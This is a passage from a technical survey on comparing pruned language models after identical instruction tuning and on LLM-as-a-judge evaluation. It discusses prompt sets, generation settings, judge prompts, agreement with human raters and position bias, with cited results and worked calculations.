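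A quick measurement of the untuned models would save work if it could predict which would be better after tuning. For base models, Zhang and colleagues found that perplexity before tuning predicted the ranking afterwards quite well, with an average τ of 0.78. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, found nearly the opposite for models of equal size. They made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, each with a different training objective, data mix or filtering, and fine-tuned them all on three kinds of task. Perplexity correctly predicted the better model in only 33% to 38% of the 1,225 possible pairs, which is worse than guessing.

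Size probably explains most of the conflict, because perplexity easily separates large models from small ones. The training objectives may also have contributed to the below-chance result. Some of the variants had learned to fill in missing stretches of text, which seems to help with later fine-tuning but isn't what ordinary perplexity measures. Most pruned models and their rivals learned by predicting the next token, so perplexity may better predict how they perform after tuning. Still, even the best predictor that Zeng and colleagues trained was wrong about a quarter of the time, so finding out which of two same-size models is better after tuning requires tuning both.

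### What tuning repairs in a pruned model

Pruning may still have harmed a model that wins half its comparisons against the unpruned model after both have had the same tuning. Pruning damages some abilities faster than others, and the ability that instruction tuning teaches is lost first.

*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* measured how pruning damaged Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. The researchers removed increasing proportions of its attention heads and feed-forward channels, without recovery training. At 30% pruning, the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model had largely lost the ability to produce output in a required data format. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly and was still over half its original level at 50% pruning. Perplexity and grammar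 test results held up longest.

The researchers conclude that much of the measured loss occurs because the pruned models fail to respond properly, even though they retain the knowledge. To check this, they sorted the pruned models' answers to GSM8K problems into correct, wrong but coherent, and degenerate. An answer counted as degenerate if it was so repetitive that a standard compression program shrank it to under 30% of its length, or if a single three-word sequence made up more than half of it. Degenerate answers rose from 0.3% in the unpruned model to 27% at 50% pruning.

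That is a large share, but it accounts for only about 30% of the failures at that level. The other 70% were coherent but wrong. The detector can't identify why, and some may have been irrelevant, but real loss of ability could still explain many of them.

The same study then tried three kinds of recovery data: Alpaca's general instructions, GSM8K's mathematics problems, and a mixture. Each recovery run used 1.5 million tokens per dataset and had a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, as the teacher. Alpaca did best, with most of the gain in instruction following, though it raised the overall average by only one point. One set of runs shows the pattern clearly. Here the researchers had used mathematics problems to decide which parts to prune:

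| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU and ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.4% | 72.3% | 54.5% |
| 40% pruned | 37.7% | 36.9% | 34.3% |
| 40% pruned, then recovery on Alpaca | 47.4% | 37.0% | 34.1% |

Recovery restored about a quarter of the lost instruction-following ability but none of the lost mathematics or knowledge. A judge would probably prefer the model after recovery, and rightly, since it does more of what users ask. But someone who saw only the win rate might think the model had regained knowledge too.

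This pattern doesn't always hold. When the researchers used passages from books to choose what to prune, Alpaca recovery at the same level barely changed the IFEval score, which went from 40.3% to 39.6%. The recovery runs were also all short. Further training on billions of tokens can restore much more than training on 1.5 million, so the warning applies mainly to light tuning, which most judged comparisons use.

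A judge may overstate the damage from pruning if the models are compared without instruction-tuning, when the pruned model is at its worst. Tuning reduces the visible damage, so the judge may then understate it.

### Learning the style of a stronger model

The tuning data for these comparisons often come from ChatGPT, and Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about what models learn from such data. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they tested whether a small open model could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers, as many researchers then hoped. Their models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and their main dataset contained about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations and some 37,000 other ChatGPT answers.

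About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written which, and rated some 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge and coding, however, the same kind of tuning brought no improvement over the base models and sometimes made them worse. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and layout. For a question about two machine-learning methods, both ChatGPT and an imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitation model's answer was wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

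Training on narrower data did add ability. Accuracy on one factual test rose sharply when Gudibande and colleagues tuned models on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled it. A broad chat dataset has too few examples on any one subject to do the same.

The study also found that GPT-4's ratings stayed roughly flat as the researchers added imitation data, but rose with the size of the base model. So a judge can still detect differences between base models that have had the same tuning, at least when those differences are as large as the one between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters. The difference between a pruned model and a competing model of the same size is usually much smaller.

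Later work mostly supports the distinction between style and ability, with limits. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of what a tuned model had learned, added only that part to the base model, and compared the result with the fully tuned model. The shallow part accounted for much of the effect, especially on safety and toxicity, but a clear gap remained on mathematics. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that others had fine-tuned for reasoning. In their published results, the fine-tuned versions led by about 27 points on average. The lead nearly vanished once every model had the same preparation.

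Only models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, stayed ahead. Pruned models are also often distilled to recover lost performance. A pruned model with a strong teacher may therefore have a real advantage that remains after identical tuning, but some of that advantage comes from the teacher.

Identical data may also affect two models differently. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) argues that tuning a base model on example answers containing facts it lacks rewards plausible guesses. Limiting the examples to facts the model already had reduced false statements and preserved its general abilities. If one pruned model has lost more knowledge than the other, the same ShareGPT answers would contain more facts that are new to it, so it might learn to guess more often. A judge that doesn't check facts could miss this. Tailoring the data to each model would help, but then the two models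 would no longer be tuned on the same data.

### Tuning settings

The choice of tuning dataset can affect the comparison even when both models are tuned on the same one. Wang and Heckel tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Some of that variation would cancel in a comparison, because both models get the same data, but perhaps not all of it. A researcher can check by tuning both models on a second dataset and seeing whether the same model wins. There is also a risk of preference leakage if a model related to the judge wrote the example answers.

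Wang and Heckel's own method avoids having to choose a dataset. It starts from one labelled example and trains the model on the test questions, rewarding the answers that the model gives most often. The results barely depend on which example it starts from. But the method needs questions with a short final answer, so it doesn't suit open-ended requests.

The tuning set should be large enough that adding more data hardly changes the result, since the levelling effect depends on diminishing returns. A badly damaged model may need more than the thousand or so pairs that are enough for an undamaged one. Small models in general seem to depend on tuning. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) cites earlier work in which smaller models gained substantially from it, while examples in the prompt helped more reliably as models grew.

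Another decision is whether to change all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

new weights = W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets the strength of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4% as many. Zhang and colleagues used rank 8 throughout and suggest that incomplete adaptation may be one reason their rankings still disagreed after tuning.

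For a pruned model, the choice between full tuning and LoRA affects what the comparison measures. Full tuning gives the model more freedom to recover lost abilities, so the result better reflects its potential. LoRA takes less compute and may leave more of the damage in place. Either is defensible if both models get the same treatment, though a less damaged model probably has less need for full tuning.

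When models are tuned with the same settings, the learning rate can be the least fair setting to share. A rate that suits one model may be too low for another or may disrupt what it has learned, particularly if one had far more pre-training. The final version of the train-before-test study tried three rates for every model on every benchmark and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. An earlier version, by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), used fixed settings for all models. Tuning raised average agreement between benchmarks from 0.51 to 0.74 in the earlier version and from 0.52 to 0.76 in the final one. Searching for the best rate may therefore make little difference to an average over 61 models, although this isn't a controlled comparison. It could still decide the result when only two models are compared.

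It is probably fairest to try the same list of learning rates on both models, with the same number of attempts. The best rate is harder to define when a judge compares the models. Measuring the loss on held-out example answers takes little compute, but it favors similarity to those answers, and the judge's ratings may depend on other qualities. Using the judge to choose the rate is closer to the goal but takes more compute, and the researcher must then use separate prompts for the final comparison.

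Chat templates cause a smaller problem of the same kind. A template is a set of markers that shows a model where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. An instruction-tuned model has learned a particular template, while a base model may have learned none. Using an unfamiliar template would put a pruned instruction-tuned model at a disadvantage unrelated to pruning. Zhang and colleagues therefore tuned each instruction-tuned model both with and without its template and kept the version that scored better on the validation questions.

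Finally, tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and a number called the seed fixes them. The pruning-recovery study ran each training only once, with one seed. Its averages over many configurations are steadier than any single run, but a difference of a point or two between two particular models could be due to chance. The same caution applies to win rates when each model is tuned only once.

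### Pruning before or after tuning

Researchers can prune a base model and instruction-tune it once, or prune an instruction-tuned model and tune it again. Pruning a base model gives a cleaner comparison with another base model, because each then has exactly one round of instruction tuning. A model pruned from an instruction-tuned parent has also had its parent's tuning, which may have been far more extensive than the new round.

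*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* compared pruning before distillation with distillation before pruning. Pruning first did better in 31 of 45 matched pairs, by an average of 0.9 points. Nearly all of that advantage came from runs that used mixed data to choose what to prune, where the gap was 2 points. The order made no significant difference in runs that used a single source of data.

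In some runs, the order had a larger effect on instruction following than on the average score. With mathematics problems as the pruning data and Alpaca as the distillation data, the model at 50% pruning scored 40.3% on IFEval if pruning came first and 33.4% if it came last. This would be expected if instruction following is the first ability that pruning destroys, because pruning last can also damage what the model learned in earlier training. Each figure comes from one run, and the parent model was already instruction-tuned in both orders, so the experiment doesn't test pruning a base model and then instruction-tuning it for the first time.

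Before LLM judges compare the models, the final round of tuning should come after pruning. If the pruned model was made from an instruction-tuned model, the fairest comparison is with the instruction-tuned version of the other model, given the same final round of tuning.

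## Choosing the prompts, the answer settings and the judge

After giving both models the same tuning, the researcher has to choose the prompts, the settings for generating answers, and the judge that will compare those answers. Each choice can change the win rate even though the models stay the same.

### Prompt sets

Xia and colleagues tested their pruned models on 1,000 ShareGPT instructions outside the tuning set. Other researchers often use one of four published sets.

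| Prompt set | Size | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ShareGPT | 1,000 instructions | Conversations that people had with ChatGPT | Mixed |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Written by hand | Ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding |
| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions | Earlier research datasets | Mostly simple requests for information |
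| Arena-Hard | 500 prompts | Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models | Difficult; over 57% coding and debugging |
| WildBench | 1,024 tasks | Logged conversations between users and chatbots | Difficult, long and varied |

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *WildBench* that requests average 165 characters in AlpacaEval, 202 in MT-Bench, 406 in Arena-Hard and 979 in WildBench. AlpacaEval includes questions as simple as what the capital of Australia is, and more than 20 requests for recipes.

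Arena-Hard and WildBench both leave out easy requests. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 user prompts. GPT-4-Turbo scored each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for expert knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts that scored below six, then drew two of the remaining prompts from each of 250 topics. For WildBench, Lin and colleagues had three language models rate the difficulty of each task and removed the tasks that all three rated as easy.

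The filtering helps tell strong models apart. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models of early 2024 and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals (ranges of plausible scores) did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench.

### Test prompts that resemble the tuning data

When the tuning pairs and the test instructions both come from ShareGPT, a test instruction may be nearly the same as one the models trained on. The models can then repeat a learned answer, so the comparison partly measures memory. Both models have the same chance to memorise, but the one less damaged by pruning may memorise more. A win is also weak evidence of how the models compare on other kinds of requests.

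Recovery training can make the comparison unequal. Lin and colleagues trace some of AlpacaEval's instructions to the project that produced Alpaca, the dataset many researchers use for recovery. A pruned model that recovered on Alpaca may therefore have been trained on requests like those in AlpacaEval, while its rival has not.

WildBench took two precautions that other researchers can copy. It compared requests using embeddings and discarded any with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another. The same filter works between a tuning set and a test set. WildBench also had the publishers of the source conversations withhold the chosen tasks, so that developers could not train on them by accident. The simplest check is to see whether the same model wins on a second test set from a different source.

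### Prompts that are too hard for small models

A hard prompt separates two models if only one can handle it. If both fail, the judge's verdict may depend only on tone or layout. Li and colleagues showed that harder prompts widen the gap between models, but the weakest model in that test was either a 70-billion-parameter model or a commercial assistant. With two pruned models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, harder prompts could just as easily narrow the gap.

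Some tests barely separate small, weak models. Lin and colleagues list Arena-Hard scores of 4.6 and 3.0 out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-2B-it, two tuned models from Meta and Google. Both have a length-controlled win rate of 5.4% on AlpacaEval. WildBench separates them better, especially with a weaker opponent. Its pairwise score runs from −100, for losing badly every time, to 100. The two models score −71.8 and −87.8 against GPT-4-Turbo, a gap of 16 points, and −27.8 and −60.8 against Llama-2-70B-chat, a gap of 33.

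Comparing the two small models directly avoids the problem of an opponent of very different quality, but both models can still fail on the same prompt. A researcher can first try the prompts on other small models and keep the prompts on which answer quality varies. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, tested this kind of screening in a pilot with 15 systems. The variance in scores due to real differences between systems rose from 0.0027 to 0.6958. The pilot was small, and its two sets of prompts differed in size, so the exact figures mean little. After screening, however, the win rate describes performance on the selected prompts, not on the requests that users typically make.

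### Answer settings

A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the temperature T determines how strongly it favours the highest ones:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score / T)

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token. This makes the answers repeatable, but it can cause a weak model to repeat the same text in a loop. Higher temperatures make loops less likely but add random variation, so researchers who use them should ideally collect several answers per prompt. Both models need the same setting. Researchers can check the setup by having one model answer every prompt twice and letting the judge compare the two sets. The win rate should be close to 50%, because the true difference is zero.

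The maximum length is the number of tokens at which the software cuts an answer off. A low limit puts the wordier model at a disadvantage because its answers end mid-sentence. The limit should be high enough that few answers reach it, and the researcher should report how many do. Long requests can also be cut off. WildBench allows requests of up to 3,000 tokens, which do not fit into a model that can process only 2,048. Some software drops the excess without warning, which may remove the actual question.

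A model ends its answer by producing a stop token. If it did not learn this during tuning, it may finish a good answer and then write the user's next message. A common cause is a bug in the tuning code that uses the stop token as padding and then excludes all padding from training. The researcher should fix the bug and retrain both models. Cutting each answer just before the first invented user message takes less work, but the same rule must apply to both models.

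Some answers will still be empty or looping, especially those from heavily pruned models. Researchers should keep these answers and count them as losses, or as ties if both models fail. Discarding them can reverse the result. Suppose a pruned model gives 100 unusable answers to 1,000 prompts, the other model gives none, and the pruned model wins 54% of the remaining 900 comparisons. Its win rate falls from 54% to 48.6% when the unusable answers are counted as losses.

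### The judge prompt

Many later judge prompts are modeled on the one Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench. It begins with the task, which is to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions.

The criteria that come next are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They include no rule for judging an answer that is detailed but wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) added explicit rules, such as putting faithful execution of the instruction first, and GPT-4's accuracy on their test rose from 77.2% to 83.7%. Lin and colleagues gave the judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, for example whether an essay has the 1,200 words the user asked for. Without the checklists, the correlation between WildBench scores and human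 ratings of the models fell from 0.925 to 0.905.

The user's request and the two answers follow, each clearly marked, with neutral labels in place of the models' names. For two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that a single prompt should contain both whole conversations. When they split the turns across prompts, GPT-4 sometimes mixed up the earlier answers.

The prompt may also ask for reasoning before the verdict, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, with the answers in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. This fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference. Zeng and colleagues, however, found that asking for an explanation lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 83.7% to 80.2%,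 while a reference answer raised it slightly, to 85.2%. Their test is about following instructions, which often involves no calculation, so an explanation may just give the judge more opportunity to reason towards the wrong choice. Many newer judges reason before answering by default, so this part of the prompt probably matters less now.

A program has to read the verdict, so the prompt must fix its format. Smaller judges don't always produce that format. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that locally run models often left out the braces around the verdict, so the researchers had to simplify the format. Larger judges can fail too. Some of Anand's reasoning judges returned nothing because the token limit left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it. When a verdict is unreadable, judging the pair again is safer than recording a default,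 which can bias the result. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the program recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A.

Finally, the prompt can allow or forbid ties. Zheng and colleagues allow them, the prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows them only if the answers are "truly indistinguishable", and Deng and colleagues forbid them. Without ties, a judge that finds no difference must still pick a winner, which adds noise and gives the order of the answers more influence. For two weak models that often fail on the same prompts, it is better to allow ties and report how many there were. Some prompts offer five verdicts, from "much better" to "much worse", to also record how strong the preference is.

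### Pairwise choice and separate scoring

A judge that scores each answer separately often gives two answers the same score. *PersEvalBench* (2026) compared separate scoring with side-by-side judging on 403 pairs in which one answer made better use of what the assistant knew about the user. With separate scores from 1 to 5, the judges gave the better answer a higher score in 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%. When they saw both answers together, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time.

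Different judges also agree more about comparisons than about scores. Anand measured how reliably a single judge could rank systems if the number of prompts were unlimited:

reliability = V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × judge))

V(system) is the variance from differences between systems, and V(system × judge) is the variance from judges favouring different systems. Adding prompts reduces neither term. With separate scoring on MT-Bench questions, reliability was 0.60 across nine judges and 0.80 across the six most recent. With pairwise choice it was 0.99, though that test included only 11 systems, some far apart in quality. Without the 2023 models it was still at least 0.95.

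The same sensitivity makes judges easier to mislead in pairwise comparisons. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gave the worse answers irrelevant features that judges like. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small OpenAI judges still picked winners when the answers' average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of ten, which was not statistically significant. Many of these verdicts changed when the judge repeated the comparison.

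Pairwise choice also doesn't measure absolute quality. A pruned model can win 60% of comparisons with its rival even if both give useless answers. Pairwise choice is still the better main measure because two models of the same size are usually close, but scoring the same answers separately takes little extra work and shows whether they are any good.

### Agreement between judges and people

The study by Zheng and colleagues did the most to establish LLM judges. In it, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B answered the MT-Bench questions. The 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes in total, with each rater comparing answers to at least 20 questions. The researchers defined agreement between two types of judge as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a random question.

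| First-turn answers | GPT-4 and people | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The better-known 85% figure leaves out more than a third of the votes, because it excludes cases where the human or GPT-4 called a tie or where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. When raters who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its explanation, they called its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

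Agreement with people is a weak standard if people judge by tone or length, so later researchers built tests in which one answer is demonstrably better. Zeng and colleagues made LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. Experts agreed on the right choice 94% of the time. In 319 of the pairs, the wrong answer was designed to look attractive, such as a polished reply to a slightly different question. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the deceptive ones. By 2026, Yang and colleagues had measured 90.0% accuracy on the full set with GLM-5.1, a newer model.

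Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, used difficult questions with known answers in science, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which gave 350 pairs of answers similar in style. As a judge, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a short prompt and 56.6% with Arena-Hard's prompt, which makes the judge write its own answer first. A verdict counted as wrong if it changed with the order of the answers, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%. Tan and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they call 50.9% no better than guessing. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 80.9%, and stronger reasoning models have come out since.

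A judge's score on JudgeBench was close to its score when solving the same problems itself. GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge and 54.6% as a solver, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and 64.6%. A current frontier model can solve nearly everything that a pruned model with 3 billion parameters might attempt, so it should usually recognise a wrong answer. Weighing two answers that are flawed in different ways is harder.

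Judges differ a great deal in how they weigh the qualities of an answer. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, and two judges chose the same winner 74% of the time on average. The judges also compared the answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and specificity. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of these comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, although all of them rated the same plan as more specific. Agreement on factual accuracy was only 64.2%, so some of the disagreement is about facts. But much of it comes from different priorities, so choosing a judge partly means choosing what counts as a good answer.

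Agreement among LLM judges doesn't show that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of court cases, found that three LLM judges agreed with one another much more than three human raters did, but their scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average human score. The human raters hardly agreed with one another, so no judge could have matched their average closely. Results on other tasks are much better. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 LLM judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores.

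### Two weak models of similar quality

These agreement figures may be too optimistic for comparing two pruned models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs of models and about 70% of the time on the closest, even with ties excluded. Their six models ranged from GPT-4 to an untuned LLaMA, so the average includes many easy decisions. A pruned model and its same-size rival are more like the closest pairs.

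The tests with a known right answer don't measure what a judge does when both answers are wrong, which will often happen when two weak models are compared. Tan and colleagues removed every question that GPT-4o always got wrong, and Zeng and colleagues kept only pairs in which one answer was objectively better.

Errors that favour neither model pull the win rate towards 50%. Suppose the pruned model's answer is really better on 60% of prompts, and the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The win rate will be

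0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

A judge that was right 90% of the time would give 58%. A modest win rate such as 54% may therefore understate a real difference. But it could also result from a judge that slightly favours one model's style, and using more prompts would not show which explanation is right. A researcher can find out more by having people label a sample of answers from the same two models.

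### When the judge changes

A win rate depends on which model is the judge. Li and colleagues had four models judge the same Arena-Hard answers and compared the resulting rankings with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation was 95% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 93% with GPT-4-Turbo, 77% with Claude 3 Opus and 71% with Llama-3-70B. Lin and colleagues found very similar rankings with three different judges on WildBench, perhaps because its checklists made the results depend less on how each judge weighs different criteria.

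A newer judge model is not always more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on three sets of answer pairs and found no significant change in accuracy from one release to the next. No judge in their study was best on every set.

Xia and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o, so their win rates are not on the same scale. Companies also update the models behind their services and eventually withdraw old ones. If the original judge is no longer available, nobody can repeat the measurement or add a new model to it. Saving the models' answers lets researchers have a new judge compare all of them again. Researchers can also avoid the problem by using a judge with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

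Many papers don't give enough detail for this. In a sample of papers with judged comparisons, Anand found that 91% named the judge but only 39% gave its version, and 20% stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation. A usable record contains:

- the judge's exact version, its settings and the dates of the judgements
- the full judge prompt, with any checklists or reference answers
- the test prompts, both models' complete answers and the settings that produced them
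- the judge's raw output for every pair, in each order
- the number of unreadable verdicts and the rule for handling them
- the number of ties and how they count towards the win rate

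## Position bias and judging in both orders

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. A judge with this bias may change its verdict when the two answers swap places. If one model's answers always came first, the bias could move its win rate by many points. Many researchers therefore have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and must then decide how to handle pairs where the two verdicts disagree.

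### The first measurements

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, measured the effect on the Vicuna Team's 80 questions. They used the team's judge prompt, which tells the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers calculated

conflict rate = pairs whose verdict changes with the order / all pairs

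| Judge | Vicuna-13B's rival | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as the judge, a researcher could have made Vicuna look far worse or far better than its rival just by choosing the order of the answers. Win rates can be equal in both orders even when individual verdicts change. With GPT-4 as the judge, four of the 80 verdicts between Vicuna and Alpaca changed with the order, but the changes cancelled out and Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in both orders.

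Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test in which GPT-3.5 answered each MT-Bench question twice, so the two answers were often nearly equal in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs, favoured the first answer for 30.0% and favoured the second for 5.0%. As a judge, GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46.2% of pairs, and Claude-v1 was consistent on 23.8%. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of its inconsistency came from a bias toward the name "Assistant A".

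Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers does little. A shorter prompt without that instruction lowered GPT-4's consistency only from 65.0% to 62.5%. Adding three worked examples of good judgments raised consistency to 77.5%, but GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same, so higher consistency does not always mean higher accuracy.

Consistency also varied with the subject of the question. It was 86% on mathematics and coding but 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. Position bias was worst on open-ended requests, which are the main use researchers have for judges.

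### Judges in 2026

Newer judges do much better on the older tests. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, 17 of them repeatedly and in both orders. On average, swapping the order of the answers changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. In the table, repeatability is the agreement between repeated runs, corrected for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement.

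| Judge | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

The researchers switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, so the same judges might do better with full reasoning. But many of the MT-Bench pairs are easy to judge.

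The same judges were far less consistent on other material. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, had judges compare two versions of an answer. Swapping their order changed 27% to 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 30% to 32% of Claude Opus 4.6's, depending on the condition. *mimeo* (2026) tested newer judges in two experiments with two questions each. Claude Opus 5 gave matching verdicts in both orders for 54% to 88% of pairs, and a version of GPT-5.6 did so for 54% to 79%.

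The *mimeo* paper also warns against comparing such figures with 50%. The rate at which a judge's two verdicts match by chance depends on how often it calls ties. They match half the time if the judge picks one of two answers at random, and a third of the time if it picks at random among a win, a loss and a tie.

Small judges, which researchers can run on their own machines, tend to be less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 44.4% of pairs for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

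The direction of the bias is hard to predict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, found that they chose whichever answer came first in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second for 4.2%. Other judges favor the second answer, and the same judge can favor the first on one task and the second on another. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), when GPT-5.4-mini gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders, it chose the first text both times in 97% of cases when judging the readability of school texts, but in only 3% when judging student essays.

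In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is not a significant lean. The paper treats GPT-4o-mini's result as a preference for the first answer. But it also describes shuffling the order between trials, and GPT-4o-mini wrote answer A, so the judge may have been favouring its own text. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second answer when comparing summaries of news articles. Of the 329 pairs where order affected the verdict, it chose the second summary both times on 273 and the first both times on 27.

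Tests that use pairs of identical answers can also miss position bias, because a judge can easily see that identical texts deserve a tie. Even the 2023 judges that Zheng and colleagues tested could do this. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges such pairs and concluded that position bias had become negligible. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that judges called every identical pair a tie but were sensitive to order when only one answer displayed citations. The answers in a position test should therefore differ in the way that the two models' answers normally do.

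Another common shortcut in evaluation software is to read the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token instead of letting the judge write an answer. This exaggerates the bias. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, looked at 924 pairs on which the judge would not have started its reply with a verdict. Swapping the answers changed 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token, compared with 47.5% of those the judge wrote out. Anyone using a local judge should check which method their software uses.

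### Telling position bias from random noise

When swapping the order of two responses changes the verdict, the cause may be position bias or random variation between runs of the judge. A judge that picked winners at random with equal probability would have a conflict rate of 50% and no position bias. To separate the two causes, researchers can run the judge on each pair at least twice in each order.

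For one pair, let p₁ be the probability that the judge prefers the pruned model's answer when it comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. Leaving ties aside, two verdicts in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the value for that order. Two verdicts in opposite orders disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average for the same order from the figure for opposite orders leaves

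extra disagreement after a swap = (p₁ − p₂)²

The difference between how often repeated verdicts disagree in opposite orders and how often they disagree in the same order is zero if order has no effect. Suppose that, over all pairs, verdicts disagree 18% of the time in opposite orders and 10% of the time in the same order. Noise alone would explain the 10%, and the other 8 points would come from position. Running this check on a sample of the pairs takes less judging than repeating the whole comparison.

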